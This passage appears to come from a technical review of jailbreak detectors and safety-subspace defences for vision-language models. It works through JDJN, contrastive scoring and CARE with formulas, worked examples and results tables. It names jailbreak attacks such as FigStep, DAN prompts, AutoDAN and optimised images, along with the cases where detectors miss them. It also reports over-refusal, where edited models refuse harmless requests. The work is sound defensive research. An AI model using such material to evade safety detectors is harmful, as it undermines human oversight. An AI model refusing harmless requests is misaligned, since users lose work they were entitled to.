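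The "Unknown" paper reports an average AUROC of 0.9999 on all three models. The additional attack does not explain the drop from this figure, because scores also fell on attacks that both papers use. The other detectors' results changed too. On LLaVA, GradSafe's AUROC against the JOOD attack fell from 0.858 to 0.663, so the test data or the settings must have changed. The lower figures are the ones to cite. Liang and colleagues also got similar averages, between 0.970 and 0.984, when they repeated the test with all 517 questions in MM-Vet v2 and more than 1,600 examples of several attacks.

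### JDJN: searching for the neurons behind a jailbreak

Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From “Sure” to “Sorry”*, first tried a simpler detector, which failed. They trained a linear classifier on the hidden states of one layer at a time, using one type of attack and one benign dataset, and tested it on three attacks and three benign datasets. At nearly every layer, the classifier almost perfectly separated the kinds of data it was trained on. But on Janus-Pro-7B, an open-weight model, accuracy at every layer fell below 80% on at least one of the six test sets.

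Gan and colleagues suspect that most of the numbers in a hidden state are unrelated to jailbreaks, but that a classifier uses them anyway. They therefore look for the few related numbers before training a classifier. They call each number in a layer's output a neuron, and those linked to jailbreaks JailNeurons.

The search starts from a jailbreak that the model answers, for instance with a reply beginning "Sure". At one layer, the output *o* passes through a mask *m*, which has an entry between 0 and 1 for every neuron:

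*o*′ = (1 − *m*) ⊙ *o*

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so a mask value of 0 leaves a neuron's output unchanged and a value of 1 sets it to zero. For example, if a layer's four neurons output (2, −1, 3, 0.5), the mask (0, 0.1, 0.9, 0) would change this to (2, −0.9, 0.3, 0.5). The later layers then use the altered output.

Gradient descent looks for the mask that minimises a sum of two terms:

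*λ*‖*m*‖₁ + cross-entropy(masked model's output, "Sorry")

The cross-entropy falls as the model becomes more likely to say "Sorry". The term ‖*m*‖₁ is the sum of the mask's entries, which is 1.0 in the example, and *λ* sets how heavily the loss penalizes suppression. Suppressing a neuron lowers the total loss only if it makes "Sorry" sufficiently more likely, so most entries end up close to zero. The model's weights stay fixed. Gan and colleagues ran 200 steps of this search with *λ* = 0.1.

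JailNeurons are the neurons whose mask value exceeds a threshold *τ*. With *λ* at 0.1 or higher and *τ* at 0.2, they made up less than 2% of all neurons in each of the four models tested. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, Gan and colleagues raised *τ* to 0.4, which selects even fewer neurons.

They repeat the search at evenly spaced layers, one in every five for LLaVA, and join the JailNeurons' values into one list. Seven layers of LLaVA contain 28,672 neurons, so keeping 2% of them would give a list of at most 573 entries. They then train a linear support vector machine to separate jailbreaks from benign inputs. This classifier places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. Once the detector is in use, the model runs as usual, without the mask suppressing any neurons, and the classifier takes the selected neurons' values as input.

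HiddenDetect measures how strongly refusal words such as "sorry" already show up in the hidden states, while JDJN looks for neurons that keep the model from refusing, even if those neurons do not resemble any word. JDJN's objective rewards only the word "Sorry", however, and replacing it with "unfortunately" at the same *τ* cut detection of an unseen attack on Janus-Pro from 85.3% to 70.6%.

The search also requires gradients and successful jailbreaks. A model that resists an attack provides few examples. For instance, FigStep succeeded on only 1% of attempts against Qwen-VL, and Gan and colleagues left it out of their tests on that model.

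### What JDJN's detection rates depend on

Gan and colleagues trained one version of the detector on JailbreakV-28K and another on FigStep, each time with MM-Vet as the benign data. The third attack, JAMLLM, alters images by following the model's gradients, and neither version had seen it. The table shows the share of successful jailbreaks that the detector caught at a false positive rate of at most 5%:

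| Model | Training attack | JailbreakV-28K | FigStep | JAMLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | JailbreakV-28K | 99.7% | 100% | 94.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | FigStep | 73.2% | 100% | 52.4% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | JailbreakV-28K | 99.6% | 100% | 85.3% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | FigStep | 83.8% | 100% | 77.6% |

The main results for LLaVA are 99.7% on the attack type used in training and 94.2% on JAMLLM. The perfect score on FigStep adds little evidence, because JailbreakV-28K already contains FigStep images. On LLaVA, 96% of the JailNeurons that Gan and colleagues found with FigStep also appeared with JailbreakV-28K.

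The same algorithm caught only about half of the JAMLLM attacks on LLaVA when it had learned from FigStep alone. Gan and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater variety in JailbreakV-28K. This explanation is plausible, and it implies that a developer needs a broad collection of working jailbreaks to get the better result.

The mask seems to help. Without it, a classifier that read every neuron in LLaVA's sampled layers caught 87.4% of JAMLLM attacks, down from 94.2%, and its false alarm rate on benign text-only prompts rose from 1.9% to 44.2%. Standard ways of simplifying a classifier did not close the gap. With principal component analysis, for example, it caught 77.5% of JAMLLM attacks.

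The detection rates for JAMLLM may still be too optimistic, because Gan and colleagues appear to have tuned the detector's settings on the test data. A developer could not do this for an attack they had never encountered. Gan and colleagues varied *τ* and the spacing of the layers, and plotted the worst accuracy across the six test sets, which include JAMLLM. They describe 0.4 as the best *τ* for LLaVA and 0.2 as the best for Janus-Pro, and the main results use these values. On Janus-Pro, using LLaVA's value of 0.4 would have lowered detection of JAMLLM from 85.3% to 61.9%.

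The limit on false positives is also based on few examples. Only a fifth of MM-Vet's questions, about 44, remained for testing, so a rate of 5% allows two false alarms. Four other benign datasets support the low rate, with false positive rates of at most 2.2% on LLaVA.

### Representational Contrastive Scoring: comparing two distances

Learning to Detect's autoencoder measures how unusual an input's pattern is. Hua, Li and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (presented at the ACL conference in July 2026) that unusualness alone is a poor indicator of an attack. A harmless question about a medical scan can be as far from a detector's benign examples as an attack is. Their method therefore compares an input's distance from benign examples with its distance from malicious ones.

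The method takes the last-token state from one middle layer and passes it through a small network that reduces 4,096 numbers to 256. Training this network means minimising *L*_dataset + 5*L*_sep. The separation term is

*L*_sep = max(0, *m_s* − ‖*μ*_benign − *μ*_malicious‖)

where each *μ* is the average position of a group and *m_s* is the distance that the groups should keep. If *m_s* were 10 and the averages were 7 apart, the penalty would be 3. At 10 or more, it would be zero.

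The dataset term pulls examples from the same dataset together and pushes examples from different datasets apart, up to its own margin. This teaches the network to recognise which dataset an example came from. The method did worse without the term, although learning to recognise sources seems risky for a detector that has to work on new ones.

Hua and colleagues offer two ways of comparing distances in the 256-dimensional space. Mahalanobis Contrastive Detection (MCD) describes each training dataset by its mean *μ* and its covariance matrix *Σ*, which records how widely the examples spread in each direction. The distance from an input *z* to a dataset is

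*D*(*z*) = √((*z* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*))

This is the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a step as short in a direction where the dataset is widely spread. The score is the distance to the nearest benign dataset minus the distance to the nearest malicious one:

*s*_MCD = min *D*_benign − min *D*_malicious

A high score means that the input is relatively close to malicious examples.

Take a plane instead of 256 dimensions, with one dataset of each kind. The benign examples centre on (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 2 horizontally and 1 vertically. The malicious examples centre on (6, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 in both directions. Three inputs then get these scores:

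| Input | Distance to benign | Distance to malicious | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| (3.5, 0) | 1.75 | 2.5 | −0.75 |
| (−6, 4) | 5 | 12.6 | −7.6 |

With a threshold of 0, MCD flags only (5, 0). The input at (3.5, 0) is closer in straight-line distance to the malicious centre than to the benign one, but it counts as benign because the benign examples spread widely in that direction. The input at (−6, 4) could represent the question about a medical scan. A one-class detector, which uses only the distance to benign examples, would give it twice the suspicion score of (5, 0), while MCD gives it the lowest score of the three.

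If (−6, 4) were a new kind of attack instead of a medical question, MCD would give it the same low score and let it through. Hua and colleagues saw a similar problem with attacks that build up over several turns of conversation. Both of their detectors failed on these at first but improved sharply after five to ten examples.

K-nearest Contrastive Detection (KCD) does not summarise the datasets. It scales every vector to length 1, finds the *k*-th nearest benign example and the *k*-th nearest malicious one, and subtracts:

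*s*_KCD = ‖*z* − *z*_(*k*),benign‖ − ‖*z* − *z*_(*k*),malicious‖

Suppose an input's two nearest benign examples are at distances of 0.3 and 0.9, and its two nearest malicious ones are at 0.5 and 0.6. With *k* = 1, the score is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, which suggests a benign input. With *k* = 2, it is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, which suggests a malicious one. The first score depends on a single benign example that happens to be nearby. Hua and colleagues use *k* = 50 so that one such example doesn't decide the result.

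They justify both scores as approximations of the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable an input is among malicious than among benign examples. In statistics, this ratio gives the best possible test when both distributions are known. For two Gaussian clusters, its logarithm is

½(*D*²_benign − *D*²_malicious) + ½ log(|*Σ*_benign| / |*Σ*_malicious|)

The MCD score can rank inputs differently from this quantity because it subtracts the distances without squaring them, although Hua and colleagues describe the two as monotonically related. An input at distances of 3 and 1 has an MCD score of 2 and a difference of squares of 8, while an input at distances of 11 and 10 has a lower score of 1 but a larger difference of squares of 21. The score is a reasonable heuristic, supported more by the test results than by the theory.

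### Results on LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL

The training set has 1,000 benign and 1,000 malicious inputs. The benign half combines MM-Vet with text-only instructions from Alpaca and OpenAssistant. The malicious half has 300 plain requests from AdvBench, 150 role-play jailbreaks known as DAN ("do anything now") prompts, and 550 cases from JailbreakV-28K without its FigStep images.

Hua and colleagues used other sources for testing. The malicious inputs include those FigStep images, images altered by optimisation, unsafe questions from XSTest, and FigStep's questions in typed form. The benign inputs are the safe questions from XSTest, the safe questions Jiang and colleagues wrote for HiddenDetect, and questions about photographs from VizWiz. Of the 900 malicious test inputs, 550 contain only text, so the detection rates depend more on typed requests than on images.

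Hua and colleagues trained the projection 20 times from different random starting points. The table gives the averages for the layer with the highest AUROC among the three they report for each method:

| Model | Detector | AUROC | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | MCD | 0.986 | 97.2% | 15.2% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | KCD | 0.977 | 94.1% | 10.1% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | HiddenDetect | 0.901 | 79.9% | 16.8% |
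| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MCD | 0.981 | 98.2% | 24.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | KCD | 0.963 | 96.1% | 17.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | HiddenDetect | 0.799 | 85.4% | 37.3% |

Both contrastive scores beat HiddenDetect on all three measures. But MCD would still block about one benign test question in seven on LLaVA and one in four on Qwen2.5-VL, even though its AUROC is above 0.98. Hua and colleagues chose the threshold on a held-out part of the training data, before testing the detector on the new sources. The high AUROC means that a better threshold exists for the test data, but a developer would have to find it without those data.

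Results also vary by chance from one training run to the next. KCD's false positive rate on LLaVA had a standard deviation of 6.1 percentage points across the 20 runs. Hua and colleagues suspect that their projection, which has around a million weights, is too large for 2,000 examples.

The hidden states separate the two classes fairly well without the projection. On the same layer of LLaVA, with the original 4,096 numbers, MCD reached an AUROC of 0.950 and KCD reached 0.961. The projection had a larger effect on accuracy at the chosen threshold, raising MCD's from 79.1% to 91.0% and KCD's from 85.3% to 92.0%. When either of the two parts of the projection's training objective was removed, the AUROC of both detectors fell to between 0.88 and 0.92, which is worse than using no projection.

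A test on another detector, JailDAM, most clearly shows the value of comparing inputs with malicious examples. JailDAM is a one-class detector that applies an autoencoder to CLIP features instead of the protected model's hidden states. When Hua and colleagues added a second autoencoder for malicious examples and used the difference between the two errors, JailDAM's AUROC on their test set rose from 0.789 to 0.915.

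Liang and colleagues tried something similar with Learning to Detect by penalising the autoencoder if it rebuilt unsafe inputs too well. The average AUROC rose slightly on LLaVA and CogVLM and fell on Qwen2.5-VL. The two findings are compatible because Learning to Detect's probes are trained on harmful requests before the autoencoder stage, so more harmful examples add less than they do for JailDAM, which had not been trained on any.

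None of the three papers compares its detector with the other two, and their scores cannot be used to rank the detectors indirectly. HiddenDetect's AUROC on LLaVA-1.6-7B was 0.922 in its developers' tests, 0.901 in tests by Hua and colleagues, and 0.823 in tests by Liang and colleagues. The model and detector were the same each time, so most of the spread probably comes from the choice of test data. That spread is far larger than the difference between Learning to Detect's 0.982 and MCD's 0.986.

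### Running costs

The published timings for the three detectors measure different things:

| Detector | Model | Published timing |
|---|---|---|
| KCD | LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.026 seconds on top of a forward pass of 0.638 seconds (about 4%) |
| MCD | LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.036 seconds on top of the same forward pass (about 5.5%) |
| Learning to Detect | LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.25 seconds, including the forward pass |
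| JDJN | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1.02 seconds to refuse a FigStep attack, against 12.08 seconds for an undefended answer |

A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers. The figures for KCD and MCD are the clearest because they measure only the extra work. The difference between the two is less meaningful, because more than half of it comes from the projection step. Both use the same kind of projection, but it took 0.022 seconds in the KCD test and 0.028 in the MCD test. KCD's search also takes longer as the number of stored examples grows, although it took only 0.004 seconds with 2,000 examples.

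JDJN's apparent twelvefold speedup applies only to attacks, because the system refuses a flagged input immediately instead of writing an answer. A benign request still needs a full answer, and the detector adds a little time. A service with mostly ordinary users would therefore gain little speed.

Learning to Detect was faster than HiddenDetect on all three models, taking 0.25 seconds against 0.67 on LLaVA, 0.62 against 0.86 on Qwen2.5-VL and 0.34 against 0.39 on CogVLM. Both need a single forward pass, and HiddenDetect's decoding adds little computation, so much of the difference on LLaVA probably comes from the software rather than the methods. Detectors that make the model write several answers are far slower. JailGuard, which has the model reply to altered copies of an input and compares the replies, took 15 to 21 seconds in the same test.

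Liang and colleagues report that training takes 12 seconds for the probes and 2 seconds for the autoencoder. The 12 seconds presumably exclude computing the hidden states, since running the 200 training examples through LLaVA one at a time, at 0.25 seconds each, would already take 50 seconds. Training is fast even with that time added. JDJN requires more computation because each of its 200 search steps sends gradients back through part of the model, and the search runs separately for each layer. It also requires working jailbreaks, and collecting them may take more resources than the computation. On LLaVA, for example, a fifth of the JailbreakV-28K attempts failed and could not serve as examples.

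## How is a safety subspace found, and how many dimensions does it have?

Researchers have used safety subspaces with between one and 256 dimensions in models of similar size. Much of this variation arises because their methods count different things.

### When one direction is not enough

The simplest estimate is the difference of means. Arditi and colleagues used it to find their refusal direction, and *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) gives the formula as

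*v* = (1/*N*₊) Σ₊ *e*(*x*) − (1/*N*₋) Σ₋ *e*(*x*)

Here *e*(*x*) is the hidden state for request *x*. The + sum is over the *N*₊ harmful requests, and the − sum is over the *N*₋ harmless ones. The calculation needs no training, but it doesn't account for how spread out each group is. A linear probe can, and according to *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* it often separates the groups more precisely.

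Both methods return a single direction, which is a problem if different kinds of harm move the hidden state in different directions. Suppose a hidden state has three numbers and the average harmless state is (0, 0, 0). Requests about fraud average (4, 1, 0), requests about weapons average (4, −1, 0), and requests that violate someone's privacy average (0, 0, 1). If the three groups are equally large, the difference between the harmful and harmless means is about (2.67, 0, 0.33). Along this direction, the fraud and weapons averages score about 4.0, but the privacy average scores about 0.12, close to the harmless average of 0.

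The evidence that safety involves several directions comes mainly from text-only models and concerns refusal more than harmfulness. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found that the directions for safety and content-policy refusals were more similar to each other than to those for refusals of unclear requests or tasks beyond the model's abilities. But steering along any of the paper's 11 directions produced the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, so directions that differ geometrically can have much the same effect.

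*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) searches for "refusal cones". A cone contains every weighted sum of a few basis vectors, with no negative weights, and the search adjusts the basis vectors until all the directions in the cone control refusal. The search found cones of up to five dimensions in every model tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

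### Decomposition, effective rank and projection

Given several directions, a researcher can stack them as the rows of a matrix *W* and apply singular value decomposition (SVD):

*W* = *U* *Σ* *V*ᵀ

The columns of *V* are perpendicular unit vectors, ordered from largest singular value to smallest. Each column's singular value *σ* is on the diagonal of *Σ*, and *σ*² is the sum of the squared projections of all the rows onto that column. The first few columns span the subspace.

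In the example, the rows are (4, 1, 0), (4, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the columns of *V* are the three coordinate axes. The squared singular values are 4² + 4² = 32 for the first axis, 1² + (−1)² = 2 for the second and 1² = 1 for the third.

Effective rank is the smallest number of directions whose squared singular values make up at least a chosen share *τ* of the total, which is often called the energy. The first axis has 32/35 of the energy, or 91%, and the first two axes have 97%. The effective rank is therefore 1 at *τ* = 0.90, 2 at *τ* = 0.95 and 3 at *τ* = 0.99.

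The result also depends on the lengths of the rows. The privacy direction is perpendicular to the other two, yet it contributes only 1/35 of the energy because it is short. Scaling every row to length 1 first lowers the first axis's share of the energy to 63% and raises the effective rank at *τ* = 0.90 from 1 to 2.

To find the part of a hidden state that lies in a subspace, put its *k* directions into the columns of a matrix *V_k* and compute

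*P* = *V_k* *V_k*ᵀ

The product *P h* is the part of state *h* inside the subspace, and (*I* − *P*)*h* is what remains after removing it, where *I* is the identity matrix. Take the subspace spanned by (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). The projection matrix has these rows:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.64 |

For *h* = (2, 5, 5), the part inside the subspace, called the projection, is (2, 4.2, 5.6) and the remainder is (0, 0.8, −0.6). Their squared lengths, 53 and 1, add up to the squared length of *h*, which is 54. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the length of the projection to measure how closely a vector aligns with a subspace. However, a state that moves away from harm along one of the directions can have as long a projection as one that moves towards it, so a detector based on a subspace must also use the state's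 position within the subspace.

### Fifty-five probes that nearly agree

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) applied this procedure to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a text-only model. They trained one linear probe for each of 55 categories of harm, such as racial hate, employment scams and weapons. They trained each probe on ten harmful prompts from its category and ten harmless ones from Alpaca, using every token position. The input to the probes was the output of the attention component, which gave slightly better results than the full hidden state.

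On held-out data, the probes averaged 90% accuracy. The 55 weight vectors had an effective rank of 1 at *τ* = 0.95 in every layer except the second-to-last. If the vectors have similar lengths, this means a typical probe points within about 13 degrees of one shared direction.

The finding suggests that harmfulness is close to one-dimensional, but the training data offer another explanation. All 55 probes appear to have used the same ten harmless prompts, so each could have learned to recognise those prompts, or Alpaca's style in general. That alone would make the weight vectors nearly parallel. Several of the study's other results fit this explanation:

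- When Shah and colleagues clustered the weight vectors, the clusters did not match the dataset's broader groups of harm. The average agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, was 0.0003.
- The ten words that most strongly triggered the weapons probe at layer 16 and the ten for the data-theft probe at layer 19 had nine words in common, including "Talal", "Halifax" and "spokesman".
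- On new data, with harmful prompts from HarmBench and harmless mathematics problems from GSM8K, the combined probes averaged only 65% accuracy.

Effective rank here measures how much the trained probes agree, so even when it is 1, other directions may also separate harmful from harmless prompts. Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction from the hidden states and trained a new probe on what was left, and the new probes still averaged 87%. The new weight vectors reached an effective rank of 1 in every layer only when *τ* was lowered to 0.84.

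Shah and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the dominant direction from the attention output in five layers and rescaled the result to its original length. On 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, the share of safe responses rose from 89% to 100% at the best setting, with a small loss of accuracy on general knowledge questions. Against AutoDAN, which evolves jailbreak prompts over many rounds, the attack success rate fell from 94% to 50%.

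Simply removing the direction had much less effect. It raised the share of safe responses from 89% to 91%, a difference of two prompts, and removing all 55 directions also gave 91%. Steering was less effective on Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the only other model Shah and colleagues tested. It greatly reduced harmful answers to the JailbreakBench requests but did not eliminate them, and AutoDAN attacks succeeded every time with or without steering.

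### CARE: separate subspaces for images and text

*Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models* (Fu, Lou and colleagues, 2026) presents CARE, a defence that builds one subspace from image tokens and another from text tokens. CARE edits the model's internal activations to make harmful answers to harmful requests less likely, but it does not flag requests.

To choose which parts of the model to edit, Fu and colleagues first blocked layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-8B and measured how attack success changed. Attack success rose most when they blocked layers 12 to 14 in Qwen2.5-VL and layers 16 to 18 in LLaVA-OneVision. They then ran two tests on those layers of LLaVA-OneVision. In one, they bypassed the feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. In the other, they made attention spread evenly over all positions. Bypassing the feed-forward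 network increased attack success far more, so CARE edits that network's output.

Blocking these parts made attacks more successful, which suggests that they help keep the model safe, although the paper calls them "unsafe channels". The abstract describes locating individual neurons, but the published experiments cover only layers and components. The choice of layers to edit may not matter much. With CARE on Qwen2.5-VL, average attack success was 11.5% for edits in layers 10 to 18, 12.1% in layers 1 to 9 and 13.8% in layers 19 to 26. The differences were larger on LLaVA-OneVision, where the middle layers gave 21.7% and the early layers 26.8%.

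**Selecting tokens.** The malicious examples are attacks that the model answered, including images from JailbreakV-28K and FigStep. The benign examples are photographs from COCO, a public image collection. Since most tokens in an attack may be unremarkable, CARE scores them and keeps the top eighth. For an image token *v_i* and a text token *t_j*, it computes the similarity

*K_ij* = exp(−‖*v_i* − *t_j*‖² / 2*σ*²)

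In this formula, *σ* is a scale set from the typical distance between tokens. The similarity is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 as they move apart. CARE subtracts a token's average similarity from each of its similarities, then adds up the squares of the differences. An image token with similarities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2 to three words has an average of 0.4 and a score of 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. A token with a similarity of 0.4 to all three words scores 0. For text, CARE compares the text tokens with one another. The scores measure how selectively a token resembles certain words, but not whether the token affects the answer.

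**Building the subspaces.** For each modality, CARE computes the covariance matrix of the malicious activations, *C_m*, and that of the benign ones, *C_b*. It then solves

*C_m* *u* = *λ* *C_b* *u*

Each solution *u* is a direction, and *λ* is the ratio of malicious to benign variance along it. For example, suppose malicious activations have variances of 9 and 4 along two axes, and benign activations have variances of 9 and 1. Ordinary principal component analysis of the malicious activations would pick the first axis, where they vary most. CARE would pick the second, because the ratio is 4 there and only 1 along the first. CARE keeps the 256 directions with the highest ratios.

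CARE subtracts each group's average before it computes the covariances, which discards the shift between the groups that a difference of means measures. If harmful requests moved every activation by the same amount in the same direction, the two covariance matrices would be identical and CARE would find nothing, although a difference of means would find the direction exactly. The 256 dimensions therefore can't be compared with the single dimension that Shah and colleagues report.

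**Editing the activations.** CARE removes the part of an activation *h* that lies in the malicious subspace and adds back a benign part:

*h*′ = *P*_safe *h* + *β*(*I* − *P*_safe) *h*_benign, with *P*_safe = *I* − *U_k* *U_k*ᵀ

In the three-dimensional example, removal left (0, 0.8, −0.6). If *h*_benign is (1, 0, 2.5), its part inside the subspace is (1, 1.2, 1.6). Adding that part with *β* = 1 gives the edited activation (1, 2, 1).

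The printed formula for *P*_safe removes a component exactly only if the columns of *U_k* are orthonormal, meaning perpendicular and of length 1. CARE rescales its directions by the benign variance, so a direction with a benign variance of 0.04 would get a column of length 5. The formula would then multiply that component by 1 − 25 = −24 instead of removing it. Making the columns orthonormal would fix this, but the paper does not describe such a step. The accompanying proof has a related problem. Its upper bound on the squared length after projection is 1 − *λ_k* times the original value. This bound is negative, and therefore impossible, if *λ_k* is above 1, and CARE selects directions with a high *λ*.

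CARE makes one edit with the image subspace and one with the text subspace, then averages the results, giving more weight to the edit that changed the activation more. If the image edit moves the activation by 6 units and the text edit moves it by 2, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. A component that only the image subspace removes then keeps a quarter of its strength.

**Ablations.** Fu and colleagues tested CARE with one of the subspaces missing. These are the attack success rates on Qwen2.5-VL, where the last two columns use images altered by optimisation to elicit either toxic text or answers to harmful requests:

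| Version | JailbreakV set | MM-SafetyBench | Optimised images, toxic text | Optimised images, harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 20.00% | 36.29% | 61.11% | 73.18% |
| Random control | 22.30% | 36.10% | 64.35% | 73.10% |
| Image subspace only | 14.30% | 17.46% | 15.51% | 27.45% |
| Text subspace only | 10.71% | 26.73% | 46.13% | 30.17% |
| Both subspaces | 6.55% | 8.72% | 4.60% | 10.68% |

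Removing the image subspace raises the success rate of images optimised to elicit toxic text from 4.60% to 46.13%. Removing the text subspace raises the attack success rate on JailbreakV, a set of mostly text jailbreaks, from 6.55% to 14.30%. As expected, each subspace helps most against attacks in its own modality. The separation is incomplete, though, because with either subspace alone, images optimised to elicit answers to harmful requests still succeed about 30% of the time.

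The random control performs no better than no defence. The paper doesn't define this control, but it presumably removes randomly chosen directions. If so, CARE's effect doesn't come from damaging the model at random. The results for LLaVA-OneVision are less reliable, because its undefended success rate on the JailbreakV set is 45.71% in the main comparison but 22.03% in the ablation, which uses the same test.

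Editing the activations also affected harmless requests. Qwen2.5-VL's MM-Vet score fell by 5.73%, and the refusal rate on a set of harmless but difficult prompts rose from 15.09% to 21.9%.

### A direction for each matched pair

CARE contrasts jailbreaks with holiday photos and street scenes, so its directions may reflect the type of picture as well as harm. *Counterfactual Neighborhood Risk Fields* (Wang, Wang et al., October 2026) proposes reducing this problem by pairing each harmful request with a benign counterpart written by a language model. The counterpart has the same topic, named entities, approximate length and reliance on the image. Only the requested behaviour changes, for instance from carrying out an attack to preventing one, or from evading a rule to complying with it.

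Each pair supplies its own direction. If *b* is the hidden state of the benign request and *q* that of the harmful one, both after a projection to a few dimensions, the direction is *a* = *q* − *b* and the midpoint is *m* = (*b* + *q*)/2. A new request with state *z* gets the score

*c* = 2(*z* − *m*) · *a* / ‖*a*‖²

At the benign end, *z* − *m* equals −*a*/2, so the score is 2 × (−½‖*a*‖²)/‖*a*‖² = −1. At the harmful end, *z* − *m* equals *a*/2 and the score is +1, while at the midpoint the score is 0.

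For example, if *b* = (1, 2) and *q* = (4, 6), then *a* = (3, 4), ‖*a*‖² = 25 and *m* = (2.5, 4). A request at (4, 4) scores 2 × 4.5/25 = 0.36, slightly towards the harmful end. A request at (−1.5, 7) is farther from both ends but scores 0, because the line from *m* to it is at a right angle to *a*. An unfamiliar picture can therefore move a request away from both ends without raising its score.

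The full method combines the directions of several pairs whose midpoints are closest to the new request, 16 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 4 for InternVL3-8B. Wang and colleagues tested on Qwen2.5-VL whether the pairing matters, using 770 validation inputs:

| Directions used | AUROC | True positive rate at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| From the nearest pairs | 0.941 | 83.6% |
| From all pairs | 0.933 | 78.2% |
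| From randomly chosen pairs | 0.861 | 56.8% |
| Nearest pairs, with directions swapped in from other pairs | 0.773 | 54.8% |

Detection got much worse when a pair was given the direction of an unrelated pair, which suggests that the direction representing harmfulness varies with context. However, combining all the pairs gave an AUROC only slightly below that of choosing the nearest ones, and the difference was within the margin of error. These results suggest that having a broad set of correctly matched pairs matters more than using local directions.

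The results for InternVL3 weaken even that conclusion. Reassigning directions between pairs gave AUROCs from 0.863 to 0.894, while the correct assignment gave 0.872. For Gemma-3-12B, Wang and colleagues dropped the pair-based detector and used word scores from the middle layers, much as HiddenDetect does.

### How far the subspace depends on data and method

In 2024, Du and colleagues introduced VLMGuard, an early attempt to find safety directions in vision-language models. It starts from an unlabelled mixture of harmless and malicious prompts like those a deployed system might receive. The version Wang and colleagues rebuilt for their comparison centres the hidden states, applies SVD and treats the prompts with the strongest projections onto the leading directions as malicious. It then trains a small classifier on these provisional labels.

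This works only if maliciousness is among the strongest sources of variation in the mixture. If the pictures differ more in subject or style, the leading directions will describe those differences instead. In the comparison, a reimplementation of VLMGuard by the developers of a competing method had an AUROC of 0.46 on Qwen2.5-VL, 0.55 on InternVL3 and 0.69 on Gemma-3. The first two are close to 0.5, the score expected from guessing.

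Even when inputs are labelled harmful, decomposing their raw activations also keeps the ordinary content of their images and prompts, as *SPARK* (2026) points out. SPARK, a defence for vision-language models, therefore runs the same input through the original model and a version with a temporary add-on trained to make unsafe answers more likely. It then applies SVD to the differences between the two sets of activations, where much of the input's ordinary content cancels out. Wang and colleagues instead keep the model fixed and change the request. SPARK's directions therefore describe a shift towards giving unsafe answers, while theirs describe a change in what the user is asking for, and there is no reason to expect the two to coincide.

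The number of dimensions may also depend on how developers trained the model. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) links nearly one-dimensional refusal representations to training data in which refusals start with the same few words. More varied openings can spread refusal over more directions. If so, measuring a subspace in one model family may not help much in predicting the subspace in another, even when the models are the same size.

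In other cases the researcher sets the number directly. *EmoRSS* (2026), which concerns text-only models, starts from a single refusal direction and a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states down into many learned features. It picks the *K* features closest to the refusal direction and calls their span the refusal subspace, which has *K* dimensions if the features are linearly independent. CARE's 256 dimensions are also set directly, as are the 8 that Wang and colleagues used for Qwen2.5-VL and the 4 they used for InternVL3.

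The choice of benign examples also affects the defended model's general performance. When Fu and colleagues added 500 Flickr images to CARE's COCO photographs, the model's MM-Vet score rose from 61.40% to 63.79%. They did not report whether the larger set changed protection against attacks.

A larger change of data and settings had a much larger effect. Wang and colleagues refitted CARE without JailbreakV-28K, since they were using that dataset for testing, and chose new layers, ranks and strengths on 100 labelled examples. The table shows average attack success over five types of attack, the MM-Vet score, and the share of answered questions in MOSSBench, a set of harmless requests that look risky:

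| Model | Attack success, before → after | MM-Vet, before → after | MOSSBench answered, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 44.4% → 12.4% | 68.2 → 35.3 | 72.0% → 15.3% |
| InternVL3-8B | 29.9% → 14.0% | 78.5 → 76.0 | 76.7% → 72.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 35.9% → 38.2% | 67.9 → 64.0 | 80.3% → 80.3% |

On Qwen2.5-VL, which Fu and colleagues had also tested, the refitted CARE still blocked most attacks, but it roughly halved the MM-Vet score and made the model refuse most of the harmless requests. The original experiments had found only a small loss. On InternVL3, the refitted version worked well and did little damage. On Gemma-3, it gave no protection, perhaps because the chosen strength of 0.0002 barely changed the model's activations. The new data and the new settings could each explain the differences, and Wang and colleagues had an interest in their own method doing better. Still,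 if the subspace captured harmfulness itself, the results should not depend this heavily on who fits it.

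## At what depth does harmfulness become readable, and do images delay it?

In models with around 30 layers, researchers have placed the signal anywhere from the fourth layer to the last few. Much of the disagreement disappears once it is clear what each team measured. Whether images delay the signal remains open. The main results come mostly from open-weight models with about 7 billion parameters:

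| Study | Measured at each layer | Inputs compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | How strongly refusal words stand out | Direct harmful requests and jailbreaks, with and without images | The signal peaks later for jailbreaks, and latest for those with generated images |
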